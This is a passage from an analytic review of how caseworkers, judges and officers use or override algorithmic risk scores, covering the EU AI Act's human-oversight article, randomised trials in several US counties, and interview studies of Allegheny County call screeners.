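This comparison doesn't require knowing how rejected applicants would have done, because it judges each manager by the average quality of the people she hired. Some green applicants also got a job after a manager had first passed them over, so the researchers could see how they did. These workers stayed longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them.

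The study suggests that these firms would have kept workers longer if their managers had followed the test more often. It doesn't show that every exception was a mistake. A manager may have made a few good exceptions among many bad ones, and may have cared about qualities that length of service doesn't capture.

### A small right to adjust can increase use of the tool

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) suggests that banning overrides could backfire, even if most overrides make decisions worse. In its experiments, participants forecast students' test scores for money and chose whether to rely on their own forecasts or those of a statistical model that they knew made mistakes.

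In one experiment, just under half of the participants chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, and about seven in ten chose it when they could. The share was nearly the same whether they could move each forecast by 10, 5 or 2 points. People seemed to want some control over the result without caring much about the amount. In another experiment, participants who could adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model was better than they were.

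A limited right to override may therefore increase deference. That is useful when the tool is good, but a manager could use the same method to get staff to accept a poor one. The participants could also refuse to use the model at all, which a probation officer usually cannot do.

Officers who may not override a tool can still get around it. Cohen and colleagues warn that officers might supervise low-risk people more closely than their level requires, or manipulate the answers that produce the score. Such changes would be harder to detect than an override with a written reason. Cohen and colleagues therefore do not recommend a ban, although their results could support one, and argue for using overrides sparingly.

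### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some stress that staff may depart from the algorithm's output, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. All of them assume that people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but Green argues that the evidence contradicts this.

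Green also argues that such rules can do harm. An agency criticised for using a biased or inaccurate tool can answer that a person makes the final decision. The rule makes the tool look safe enough to adopt, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who failed to override it. Dietvorst and colleagues found satisfaction among people with a token right to adjust, which makes the worry more plausible, since staff may feel in control of a tool they hardly ever correct.

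*El Estado algorítmico*, an article on VioGén and the Catalan prison tool RisCanvi, similarly argues that the European Union's requirement for human oversight is ineffective in practice. That requirement does not yet apply to high-risk systems, so the claim is better read as a forecast based on how officials treat existing tools.

Discretion was beneficial in some cases. During Allegheny's software fault, hotline staff investigated many families whose scores were wrongly low, and their discretion kept the racial gap smaller than the score alone would have. A tenth of the bail judges beat the algorithm. Virginia's judges took account of youth, as many people would want a court to do. These agencies would have lost such benefits if they had removed discretion because most overrides elsewhere were poor.

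These cases are evidence against a general claim that people can't correct algorithms, but they give little support to the policies Green criticises. A right to override helped in some places and did harm in others, so an agency can't assume that having one makes its tool safe. Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption. The federal probation system could not easily have met these requirements for its discretionary overrides. Allegheny would have had no records from its own tool before launch, which suggests that some evidence has to come from a trial period.

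### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, takes the approach that Green distrusts, but sets it out in more detail than most of the policies in that survey. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring, policing and the courts. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

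The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, and to interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use it in a particular case, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system. The article also requires that they be enabled to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

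Being aware of automation bias is probably a weak safeguard, judging by the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial. Article 14 does not require staff to judge a case before seeing the output, and it sets no standard for how often their overrides should be right. An organisation could therefore comply even if its staff's overrides made its decisions worse.

It is unclear how the article would apply to a one-way rule like VioGén's, which lets Spanish officers raise a rating but not lower it. The duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so Spain could argue that the restriction protects victims. VioGén might also fall outside the Act's definition of an AI system, since Eticas describes the version it audited as a fairly simple weighted questionnaire.

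Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, law enforcement and justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in its October 2026 update, explains that the EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the amendments delayed the rules without fixing the law's problems.

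## Randomised trials in working agencies

Records of overrides show what staff did with a score, but not what they would have done without one. A trial can show this by giving staff a score for some real cases, chosen at random, and withholding it for the rest. With enough cases, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including how the families would have fared if left alone. Researchers have run such trials in three child protection agencies and a bail court. None of the four varied whether staff judged a case before or after seeing the score, so they give only indirect evidence about human-first designs.

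### Larimer County: assigning whole households

*Better Together?*, by Grimon and Mills, covers 4,681 children named in 2,832 referrals to a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) identifies the county as Larimer. Teams of about five workers met there each weekday morning. After someone read out the caller's account, a team member looked up the referral in the tool. For about half the households, the screen showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child and highlighted the highest score, while for the others it showed no score. The team then talked until everyone agreed on a decision.

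A household kept its original assignment if someone reported it again, so families in the comparison group went without a score for the whole trial. The teams' notes record a score for at least 73 per cent of the children who had one available. The share whose teams looked at the score is probably higher, because some teams may have looked without writing it down. Grimon and Mills compare all the children whose teams could see a score with all those whose teams could not, whether or not anyone looked.

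The researchers measured harm using statewide hospital records, which the agency's decisions could not distort in the way they might distort its own records of removals or repeat referrals. Their plan in the AEA RCT Registry (2020), a public register of economics experiments, predates the trial. The table gives hospital visits or admissions per 1,000 children, starting 30 days after the first referral. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect.

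| Type of hospital visit | Without a score | Change with a score | Change in per cent | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 543 | −69 | −13 | 0.11 |
| Injury | 166 | −34 | −21 | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 137 | −16 | −12 | 0.34 |
| Exposure to drugs or alcohol | 79 | −34 | −44 | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −5 | −34 | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 12 | −2 | −16 | 0.59 |

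All six figures fell, but none significantly at the 5 per cent level. Grimon and Mills therefore rely mainly on a harm index that weights the six equally. It fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than those who did not.

The plan listed the six outcomes but not this way of combining them. Other ways gave similar results, and the weakest was a simple count of separate hospital visits (p = 0.10). The index also depends heavily on a few children. Access to the score cut the share of children in the worst 1 per cent of the index from about 1.5 to 0.6 per cent, a difference of about 20 children. Children in that group were between 2.6 and 29 standard deviations above the average. If the 20 would otherwise have averaged just under six standard deviations above it, they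 could account for the whole effect.

A further check supports the result. For 11 per cent of the children assigned to have a score, the team tried to view it but the tool was temporarily down. These children fared about as badly as the comparison group, so being assigned a score evidently did not help a child if nobody could see it, though this check involves only about 250 children.

The estimated fall in injuries has shrunk over time. The American Economic Association's *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services* (2024), a set of conference abstracts, gives 32 per cent, and another earlier version of the paper gave 29 per cent. The 2024 abstract also reported that teams that saw a score became less likely to investigate high-scoring children. That pattern disappeared when Grimon and Mills later excluded from the analysis 544 children whose referrals had gone to overflow meetings where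 nobody used the tool.

Grimon and Mills also corrected a software error that had made the narrowing of health gaps between groups look highly statistically significant. In the current version, the gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income still shrink by half or more, but these changes could be due to chance. The tool's developers handled the random assignment and made a separate coding error, which Grimon and Mills dealt with by dropping some children and adjusting for the number of siblings. A replication in another county would be more useful than further analysis of the same data.

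### Better choices without more investigations

Access to the score did not detectably change how many families the teams investigated. They investigated about 30 per cent of the children. Harm can still fall if the same number of visits go to different families. Suppose a county investigates 300 of 1,000 children, and 100 of the 1,000 will be badly hurt unless somebody visits. If the teams reach 50 of those 100 instead of 40, they leave 50 in danger rather than 60, without making any extra visits.

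Surprisingly, children in Larimer with high scores were about as likely to get an investigation as those with low scores, whether or not the teams had the tool. Grimon and Mills suggest two reasons. State law requires an investigation for some allegations and rules it out for others, whatever the family's history. The agency also knew many of the high-scoring families well already. In the previous year it had investigated 30 per cent of the children with the top score, so another visit might have achieved little.

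To find out whether the teams chose better in some other way, Grimon and Mills compared the children whose referrals the teams closed. Random assignment means the two groups of children faced the same dangers to begin with. If the closed cases in one group turn out better, the teams in that group probably sent more of the endangered children for investigation. Among closed cases, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had a score, a difference that narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5 per cent level.

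Investigators found injuries on 6 per cent of the children they investigated when the team had no score, and on about 11 per cent when it had one. The investigators did not receive the scores, so they are unlikely to have found more injuries by searching more thoroughly. More probably, teams with a score were better at sending investigators to children who were already hurt.

The teams also seem to have treated Black children differently. When they didn't see the scores, they were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-median score than another child with a similar score. When they saw the scores, the two rates were close. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so the size of the gap is very uncertain, even if the direction is right.

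### What the teams wrote in their notes

If the teams did not follow the score, it must have helped them less directly. Grimon and Mills used notes from the teams' discussions to look for changes in what people talked about. They trained a language-processing model on notes from about 11,000 referrals to sort the text into 131 topics, then tested how well the topics predicted whether a team had access to a score. The predictions had an AUC of about 0.55, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the discussions changed only slightly.

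The topics were hard to interpret, so Grimon and Mills also counted words in two categories they thought the tool might affect: family structure (such as "sibling" and "custody") and time (such as "new", "prior", "immediate" and "sober"). When a score was available, the share of notes with a family-structure word rose by 4.1 percentage points (p = 0.06), and the share with a time word rose by 4.3 points (p = 0.04). The increase in time words came from children with scores in the top three-fifths, who tend to have longer histories.

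Grimon and Mills interpret this as teams shifting their attention to information that the score leaves out. The Larimer model uses a family's past records but not the current allegation. Suppose the hungry seven-year-old scores 18. His team can see at once that the history is serious and ask what has changed, such as whether the mother is drinking again or who has custody, when it might otherwise have spent most of its meeting reading old files aloud. That would be the opposite of the danger described earlier, in which a worker who sees the score early goes back to the records that the tool has already used.

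The word counts are weak support for this account. "Prior" and "history" are also time words, and they refer to exactly what the score summarises. The tool also listed a score for each child, so a note-taker might mention siblings because several numbers were on the screen. Neither list shows whether a team thought harder about custody or only wrote the word down.

The pattern of benefits fits somewhat better. Nearly all of the reduction in harm came from complicated referrals, meaning those where the notes expressed uncertainty, discussion lasted at least 15 minutes or the child had recently been to hospital. Grimon and Mills argue that the score saved the teams some searching, letting them put more effort into the hard parts of these cases. But these children also suffered the most harm without the tool, so there was more harm to prevent. Average discussion time did not change significantly,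 so any time saved on the files must have gone into the rest of the conversation.

Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded people to consider the family's history. A trial could test this by telling some teams that a family has a history without showing them a score.

The Larimer researchers think it helped that the model did not use the allegation, because workers knew what they could contribute that the tool could not. Allegheny added allegations to Version 2 of its tool at its screeners' request. Including them may improve a model's predictions but leave staff less sure of their role. The Larimer trial used only one version of the tool, so it did not test which choice is better.

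### What the score alone would have done

The law did not allow the county to let the tool decide by itself, so the trial has no group of children screened purely by score. Grimon and Mills estimate what would have happened to such a group. They rank the comparison children by score and suppose that the county investigates the top 30 per cent, the same share as the teams did. Each child then falls into one of four groups:

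| Team without a score | Score alone | How the child's harm is estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Investigates | Investigates | Harm that actually occurred |
| Closes | Closes | Harm that actually occurred |
| Investigates | Closes | Harm that actually occurred, assuming the visit made no difference |
| Closes | Investigates | Harm that actually occurred, less the assumed benefit of a visit |

The third row is generous to the algorithm, because it assumes that children lose nothing when the algorithm cancels their visit. For the fourth row, Grimon and Mills use the formula

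$$\text{estimated harm} = \max(y - R,\; H_{\min})$$

where $y$ is the child's harm index, $R$ is the assumed benefit of an investigation and $H_{\min}$ is the index of a child with no relevant hospital visits. Suppose a team without a score closes the boy's case, and his later hospital visits put him at 0.8. If an investigation is worth 0.5, the estimate for him under the algorithm is 0.3. A child who never went to hospital is already at the minimum, so an investigation can't improve the figure.

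Nobody knows the true value of $R$, so Grimon and Mills try a range. When they assume a benefit of less than one standard deviation, which they consider realistic, the children whose teams had a score did better than the estimate for the algorithm alone, though the difference could be due to chance. With larger assumed benefits, the two are about equal. Grimon and Mills conclude that people with the tool probably outperformed the tool alone. This is a reasonable reading, given how far the assumptions favour the algorithm, but the data do not rule out equal performance. The model also never used the caller's account, and one that did might be harder to outperform.

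A county could also keep its teams but require them to investigate the highest scores. In the comparison group, where teams worked without the tool, children who scored 20 and whose cases the teams closed went on to suffer harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see the score, the figure was only about 0.1. A compulsory rule might therefore have prevented a good deal of harm where teams lacked the tool, but much less where they had it. The drop from 0.6 to 0.1 is based on few children and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.07).

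Larimer's results complicate the case for defaults. Rittenhouse and colleagues credit Allegheny's high-risk default with much of the improvement there, but Larimer's teams seem to have found the high-scoring children who were in danger without one. The difference may arise because a team of five discussed every referral in Larimer, whereas in Allegheny a supervisor may settle one in a short conversation with a screener.

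Selecting purely by score would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did on their own, with no sign of a larger reduction in harm for those groups. The comparison of who would be investigated only counts which children the algorithm would have chosen, so unlike the estimates of harm, it needs no assumption about the benefit of a visit.

### Douglas County: a late score and shifting groups

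Douglas County's trial began earlier, in February 2019, and was planned to last a year, according to *Douglas County Decision Aid*, a page by the tool's developers at the Centre for Social Data Analytics. Vaithianathan and colleagues describe the evaluation as independent of them. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman ran it and published the results in 2025. They randomised by team and day, so on a given day some teams could see scores for their referrals and others could not. Teams with access looked at the score after their discussion. Eiermann and colleagues analysed recorded meetings for *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* and found that the teams kept closely to this order.

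Effects on decisions were small. *Better Together?* describes a slight reduction in discussion time and some change in investigation rates. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services, drawing on a 2023 version of the study, puts the time saved at about 5 per cent per referral, or 30 seconds of a ten-minute discussion. This saving is curious because teams saw the score only at the end. Perhaps they spent less time on the old files because they knew a summary was coming, in which case the score was influencing the discussion before anyone saw it.

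The trial was also meant to measure later referrals and foster care placements, but its design made this difficult. A family that was referred again went to a new team on a new day, and that team might or might not have access to the score. If half of the teams had access, a family with three referrals had a seven in eight chance of reaching one of them at least once. After a few months, many families in the comparison group would have done so too, and any difference between the groups would have faded. The pandemic also disrupted the trial. For both reasons, the trial had too little statistical power to show whether children were better off.

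Randomising by team and day has the advantage that a team given scores sees them for every referral in a meeting, and so works as it would if the county had adopted the tool outright. In Larimer, the same team saw a score for one family and none for the next, and might have carried habits from one case to the other. Grimon and Mills looked for such spillovers and found none, although their estimates were imprecise.

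### Northampton County: supervisors who acted on high scores

Staff in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, did act more on high scores in a trial covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*). Supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny, received the score alongside the standard case records, which makes the design tool-first.

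Access to the score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later maltreatment referrals fell. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes. Of the four trials, this one shows the clearest deference to a score, and that deference seems to have been useful.

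How useful the score was depends on what caused the fall in referrals. A child in foster care is no longer living in the home that people reported, so the extra placements could explain part of the fall, whether or not those children needed to leave. Services to families who stayed together may account for the rest. Repeat referrals are also a noisy measure of harm. In Larimer, referrals from the police fell by 12.5 per cent when teams had a score and those from education staff rose by 7.6 per cent, but both changes could be due to chance. Hospital records for the Northampton children would help to show whether harm fell.

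The extra placements also show why Allegheny is wary of letting investigators see the score. When a score predicts removal from home, acting on it can make the prediction come true. If Northampton's score also predicts removal, a model retrained on the new records would learn from removals that the score helped cause.

### Dane County: one judge and a bail tool

Outside child protection, Imai and colleagues (2023) studied a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random selection of cases, a judge received a report from the Public Safety Assessment, which rates defendants' risk of missing court or committing a crime before trial. This design was also tool-first, because the judge had the report and the other case papers when making the bail decision. In the preliminary data, the report had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

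In a later paper on the same trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) found that the report did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. They also found that the tool's recommendations alone would generally have done worse than the judge, with or without the report. They put bounds on outcomes that nobody could observe, much as Grimon and Mills do for the children the algorithm would have chosen.

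*Better Together?* points out that the trial evaluated only one judge. Judges differ a lot, and Angelova and colleagues found that only one bail judge in ten beat an algorithm when overriding it. The Dane County result may describe a judge who was already good at the job, and a trial with a more typical judge could have come out differently.

### Why high scores led to action in one place and not another

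The four trials differ in almost everything that might affect how people use a score.

| | Larimer | Douglas | Northampton | Dane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to investigate | Whether to investigate | Which cases need closer scrutiny | Bail |
| Who decides | Team | Team | Supervisor | Judge |
| When the score appears | After the allegation, before discussion | After discussion | With the case records | With the case papers |
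| Effect on decisions | Different families investigated, but not by score | Small | More placements and services at the highest scores | Little overall |

The task is probably the most important difference between Larimer and Northampton. A team deciding whether to investigate must judge whether this week's allegation meets the legal standard, and a long history can't make up for a trivial complaint. A supervisor deciding how closely to follow a case has more reason to care about the family's longer-term prospects, which this kind of score predicts. If the hungry boy scores 18, the score is little help in judging whether his dirty clothes amount to neglect, but it is more relevant to whether the family needs months of support.

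A team member who wants to follow a score also has to persuade the others, who may know something about the family that counts against the score, while a supervisor can decide by herself. She may also worry about having to explain later why she ignored a score of 18. In Larimer, larger teams reduced some gaps between groups of children more than smaller teams did, but the county did not assign team size at random.

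The timing of the score fits some of the results, but showing it early is evidently not enough to make people follow it. The score had little effect in Douglas, where it came last, and the most effect in Northampton, where it arrived with the records. The laboratory experiments likewise found that people follow advice more when they see it early. But Dane County's judge also had the tool's output before deciding and hardly responded to it. Larimer's teams heard the score before their discussion, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often.

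The Douglas and Larimer trials are the best pair for judging the effect of order, because both used teams and similar tools from the same developers in the same state. The comparison is still poor, because the Douglas trial could not have detected a reduction in harm as small as Larimer's. The late score may therefore have helped children in Douglas without the trial detecting it.

Some of the contrast may come from what each trial could measure. In Larimer, only 2.2 per cent of children were removed from home during the trial, so Grimon and Mills had roughly a one in five chance of detecting a 15 per cent change in removals. A rise in placements among the highest-scoring children, like the one in Northampton, could have occurred in Larimer without being detected.

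The effect of a score may also fade over time. Haim and Vaithianathan found that in another western county it was strongest in the first months and then faded. In Larimer, the reduction in harm was similar across the first three quarters of children to enter the sample and absent in the last quarter. But the last group had little time to go to hospital before the trial ended, so the effect may not have faded. None of the trials followed staff for long enough to show how they use a score after several years.

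Varying the order of score and rating within one agency would hold the task, staff and tool constant. A county like Allegheny, whose screeners already rate each referral, could show the score before the rating for a random half of its referrals and after it for the rest. If the county screens in about half of all referrals, it would need roughly 4,400 in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points in that share. In 2017 Allegheny received 11,751 referrals of the kind it may close, so a trial would take about nine months, or somewhat longer to allow for families who appear more than once. Finding out whether one order left children safer would take far more referrals, since even Larimer's comparison of a score with no score only just reached significance.

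## Recorded meetings and interviews with screeners

A trial can show that a score changed decisions without showing how people used it. The written notes from Larimer's teams are only a note-taker's summaries, but Douglas County filmed some of its meetings, so Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues could study what staff said when a score appeared.

### Forty-one meetings in Douglas County

The county filmed 52 meetings soon after it introduced the tool, and 41 of the recordings survived. They cover 207 referrals, about five per meeting. Only a random subset of these referrals went to teams with access to the score, and the published study doesn't report how many did.

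Teams first looked up the family's history with child protection and the courts. They then read the new report, discussed it and reached a view. Teams with access to the score opened it only after that. Teams spent about 12 minutes on a referral on average, including three on the history, four and a half on the report and three on the first discussion. That left less than two minutes for everything else, including the score.

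This is a human-first design, but the team's first view was not fully independent of the score. Much of what the score summarises is the child protection history that staff read at the start. Staff also tried to guess the score before they opened it, and expected a high one for any family with a long history, so the expected score may have influenced their first view.

### Scores that agreed and scores in the middle

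When the score matched the team's view, staff noted this and went on to the next referral. They said that a low score after a decision to screen out "makes sense" or "sounds about right". Eiermann and colleagues found no case where anyone questioned a score that agreed with the team. Some questioning would have been reasonable, because the team and the model had used much of the same history and could have made the same mistake.

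Middling scores had little effect. One team could not decide whether a complex referral justified an investigation, then saw that the score was 8. One member responded, "eh?" Another caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and a third called such scores useless. The score therefore helped least when a team was unsure and might have welcomed help.

The screen also showed the predicted chance of removal from home at each score, which was below 5 per cent for scores under 9 and 35 per cent for a score of 20. Staff could have agreed on a percentage above which they would investigate, but in the transcripts they discussed only the score. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that staff may have overlooked the percentages, or found them too similar in the middle of the scale to be useful.

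### Explaining away a surprising score

Staff talked most about scores they had not expected, usually to explain why those scores were wrong. In one meeting a caseworker guessed 8 and learned that the score was 15. After hearing that the family's history was "not too bad", the caseworker decided to "stick with 8".

A common explanation was that the model relied too much on the past. One team screened out a referral with a score of 19 because the concerns about the parents' drug use were old and the agency had already investigated them. Staff also thought the model gave too much weight to particular facts, such as drinking, even when the parents had been sober for two weeks. Other explanations concerned information the model could not have. In one case, staff thought the score reflected old allegations against a parent the child no longer stayed with overnight.

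The third kind of explanation is often a good reason to depart from a score, since the Douglas model doesn't use what the caller describes. The claims about drinking are weaker, because staff did not know how the model weighted it. Staff also held some false beliefs, such as that a parent's criminal record would raise the score. The model doesn't use criminal records, so a team that discounts a score of 17 because of an old conviction is correcting for something that never affected it.

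All staff had received three hours of training, which covered the kinds of records behind the score. Some admitted they had not read the training materials.

### The two decisions that changed

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the final decision. In the first, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse that lacked important details. The child had cuts that might have come from scratching, but nobody could rule out abuse. The score was 16, and a caseworker then urged the others to take the uncertainty seriously.

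The second case was an allegation of sexual abuse. The team had screened it out because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker said "I don't feel comfortable" and argued that somebody needed to talk to the family. The team messaged the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed combining the two into one investigation.

In both cases, the score seems to have worked by making staff reconsider evidence they already had, and the change was towards investigation. This fits the results of the wider Douglas trial, in which teams with a score were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk referrals and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones.

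A team could also have a reason to follow a high score without believing it. In one discussion, staff worried that a supervisor would overturn their screen-out decision "because of the score".

### How much the regression can show

Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether decisions to screen in were related to the scores. In a logistic regression, each extra point was associated with a change of −0.02 in the log odds of screening in (standard error 0.04, p = 0.72). They take this to confirm that scores rarely made staff reconsider.

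A null result from so small a sample is weak evidence. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.06. At the upper end, a score of 20 would multiply the odds of screening in, compared with a score of 1, by

$$e^{0.06 \times 19} \approx 3.1$$

If teams screened in 30 per cent of referrals with a score of 1, they would then screen in about 57 per cent of those with a score of 20. The data are compatible with a relationship that strong and with a strong one in the opposite direction.

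The study gives no sample size for the regression, but the standard error allows a rough estimate. If the scores were spread evenly from 1 to 20 and teams screened in about half of the referrals, a standard error of 0.04 would imply roughly 75 referrals, or between 60 and 100 after allowing for rounding. Two changed decisions would then be about 3 per cent of the referrals with a score. The share would be higher among referrals where the score and the team disagreed. If these were a third of the 75, the share would be 8 per cent, not far from the 5 per cent of disagreements in which Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists revised their first reading.

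The regression's main problem is that it compares scores with final decisions, and a larger sample would not solve that. Before Allegheny had a tool, its staff already screened in more of the referrals that the model would have scored highly, so decisions can correlate with scores that nobody has seen. Scores can also influence decisions without producing a correlation. In Larimer, decisions were hardly related to scores with or without the tool, yet *Better Together?* found signs that teams with a score chose different families. To measure influence, researchers need to know what the team wanted to do before and after it saw the score. The transcripts show this, so the count of two changed decisions is better evidence than the regression.

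### Protected from the score or attached to a view

The teams may have changed so few decisions because judging first protected them from automation bias, as Douglas County might hope. A team that has already discussed the evidence has its own reasons to weigh against a surprising score. But the teams may also have settled on a view and explained away anything that contradicted it, much like the egocentric discounting that Yaniv found in individuals.

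Staff questioned only the scores they disagreed with. This suggests some attachment to their first view but does not prove it, since a careful team would also spend more time on a surprise than on a confirmation. Another possible explanation is that the score added little, because it does not measure whether this week's report justifies an investigation, and staff had just read much of the history behind it.

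The study can't separate these explanations, because every team that had a score saw it last. Comparing these teams with teams that saw it first would show whether the order mattered. Following the children whose referrals a team closed despite a high score would help show whether the team was right to do so.

The transcripts are also limited to one county in the tool's early days, and staff knew that researchers were watching. They would not show a caseworker silently changing her mind. Other researchers can't recheck the recordings, because the agreement with the county forbids sharing them and requires that they eventually be destroyed.

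*A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies* (Farley, Loper and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar routine, based on 26 interviews and seven observations at two county agencies. Supervisors opened the score during a team meeting. The team compared it with their discussion and made a decision that might or might not match the score. Supervisors in particular valued the score as extra information and a source of accountability, but staff complained that it often did not fit the content of the referral or the legal requirements.

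*Implementing Algorithmic Decision-Making Tools in Child Welfare Systems*, an article by much of the same team (Gibbs, Loper and colleagues), starts from the premise that such tools work only if staff adopt them and use them consistently. In Douglas, teams opened the score when they were supposed to but still rarely changed a decision, which suggests that adoption and consistent use may not be enough.

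### A survey in Allegheny's first months

Allegheny County commissioned an evaluation of how its staff responded to the tool. Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018) surveyed 16 call screeners roughly two months after the tool's August 2016 launch and 18 in early 2017.

It also helps settle whether screeners could change their ratings after seeing the score, which is unclear from the county's flow chart. One screener asked the county to stop locking the risk and safety boxes once a screener had viewed the score. The software therefore seems to have prevented changes to the first ratings, at least in the early version.

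Before the tool, screeners gathered information and supervisors made the decisions. Allegheny County began asking screeners for ratings and a recommendation when it introduced the score. Studies that compare the county's decisions before and after August 2016 therefore measure the combined effect of these changes, and some of what they attribute to the score may come from asking screeners to judge each case.

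In the second survey, seven of the 18 screeners said they always or mostly used the score to inform their recommendation, six said sometimes, and five said rarely or never. Three who did not use it said they had formed their recommendation before running the tool. Eleven said they rarely or never searched the records more thoroughly after a high score, and most of those who explained why said they had already done the search.

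Half of the screeners were confident that the tool could assess risk accurately, and 15 of the 18 had at least occasionally seen a score that seemed wrong. A software fault that De-Arteaga and colleagues later studied was in fact distorting scores at the time. When a score looked wrong, about half of the screeners told a supervisor and three went back to the records.

### Guessing at the model

In July 2021, researchers spent about 37 hours with nine screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny. They watched staff make 21 recommendations or decisions with the tool and interviewed all 13 staff members. The visits led to two 2022 papers, *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues) and *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues).

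The papers differ on when screeners made their recommendation, which matters for a human-first design. Cheng and colleagues describe screeners making a recommendation and then running the tool, while Kawakami and colleagues describe them using the score to make the recommendation. Practice may have varied between screeners, as the earlier survey suggests. If so, locking the ratings protected only part of a screener's first judgement.

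The county had told staff little about how the model worked, to stop them from manipulating its inputs. Staff worked it out for themselves by placing informal bets on the next score, discussing surprising scores across their desks and rerunning the tool after small changes. Kawakami and colleagues found that many of their beliefs were broadly right. Staff knew, for instance, that repeated referrals and very young children raised the score.

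Other beliefs were wrong. Staff thought larger families scored higher, but in the model each additional child slightly lowers the score. Many also thought claiming public benefits still raised the score, although the county had removed benefits data in 2018. One screener told the researchers that the allegation had no effect on the score, then added new allegations to a referral and watched the score rise. A supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data. Such experiences made some staff regard the tool as unreliable.

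Keeping the model secret did not entirely stop people from adjusting its inputs. One participant avoided entering too many types of allegation if they might raise the score unfairly. When a screener does this, the score partly reflects her own opinion, so a score that agrees with her recommendation supports it less than it appears to.

De-Arteaga and colleagues had suggested that the lack of explanations might help staff catch errors, but the interviews suggest that staff who don't know what went into a score may also reject it for a reason that does not apply.

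### Agreeing without believing

Staff also described following the tool when they thought it was wrong. Several had attended or heard about monthly meetings where the county's analysts discussed how often staff overrode the high-risk default. Nobody knew of an official limit, but some felt they had crossed an unspoken one. One supervisor said that "someone's watching" to make sure most high-risk referrals went to an investigator. Another worker said they did not want "to be accused of not using the tool".

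Having to write a reason for an override added to this pressure. The tool's designers wanted the requirement to make people stop and think, and to collect feedback on scores that might be wrong. Staff found it tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. When they got a reply, it often explained why the score had been right. Some had stopped sending feedback, and staff believed they now disagreed with the tool less than they used to.

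This is deference without automation bias, because the worker has noticed the problem and follows the score anyway. A county could not fix it by training workers to be more sceptical. Having them judge the case before seeing the score would not fix it either, since these workers already had a view of their own.

There was also pressure to override the high-risk default. Investigators never see the score, and some complained to a supervisor about cases she had sent them only because of the default. During the visits, she closed a referral that scored 13, partly to spare investigators the work.

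Interviews with only 13 people can't show how often any of this changes a decision. Staff could also be wrong about the tool's overall effects. One screener thought that always following the tool would require at least 50 per cent more investigators. Cheng and colleagues' figures for 2016 to 2018 imply that investigating every child with a score of 15 or more would have increased the number screened in by about 7 per cent. The screener may have had a newer version of the tool or a stricter rule in mind, but the difference is large.

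### Whether staff corrected the tool

Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions with those the tool would have made alone. They counted each child in each referral and assumed the tool would screen in every child who scored 15 or more. The table gives the percentage of children screened in, leaving out referrals where staff had no choice.

| | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
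|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5 | 41.2 | 11.3 |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8 | 52.8 | 9.0 |
| Tool alone | 71.0 | 51.0 | 20.0 |

The racial gap when staff used the tool was less than half what it would have been with the tool alone. This comparison uses a cut-off of 15, which favours the result because only one other cut-off from 10 to 20 gave the tool a larger gap. However, staff had the smaller gap at every cut-off in that range.

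The staff's explanation was that they looked at the whole case and adjusted for the tool's faults. Nine of the 13 said it scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services, which is more common among Black families. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), the researchers' own summary, quotes a worker who said a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Five screeners said they considered race to account for bias in who gets reported. Others said they ignored race, and one supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome".

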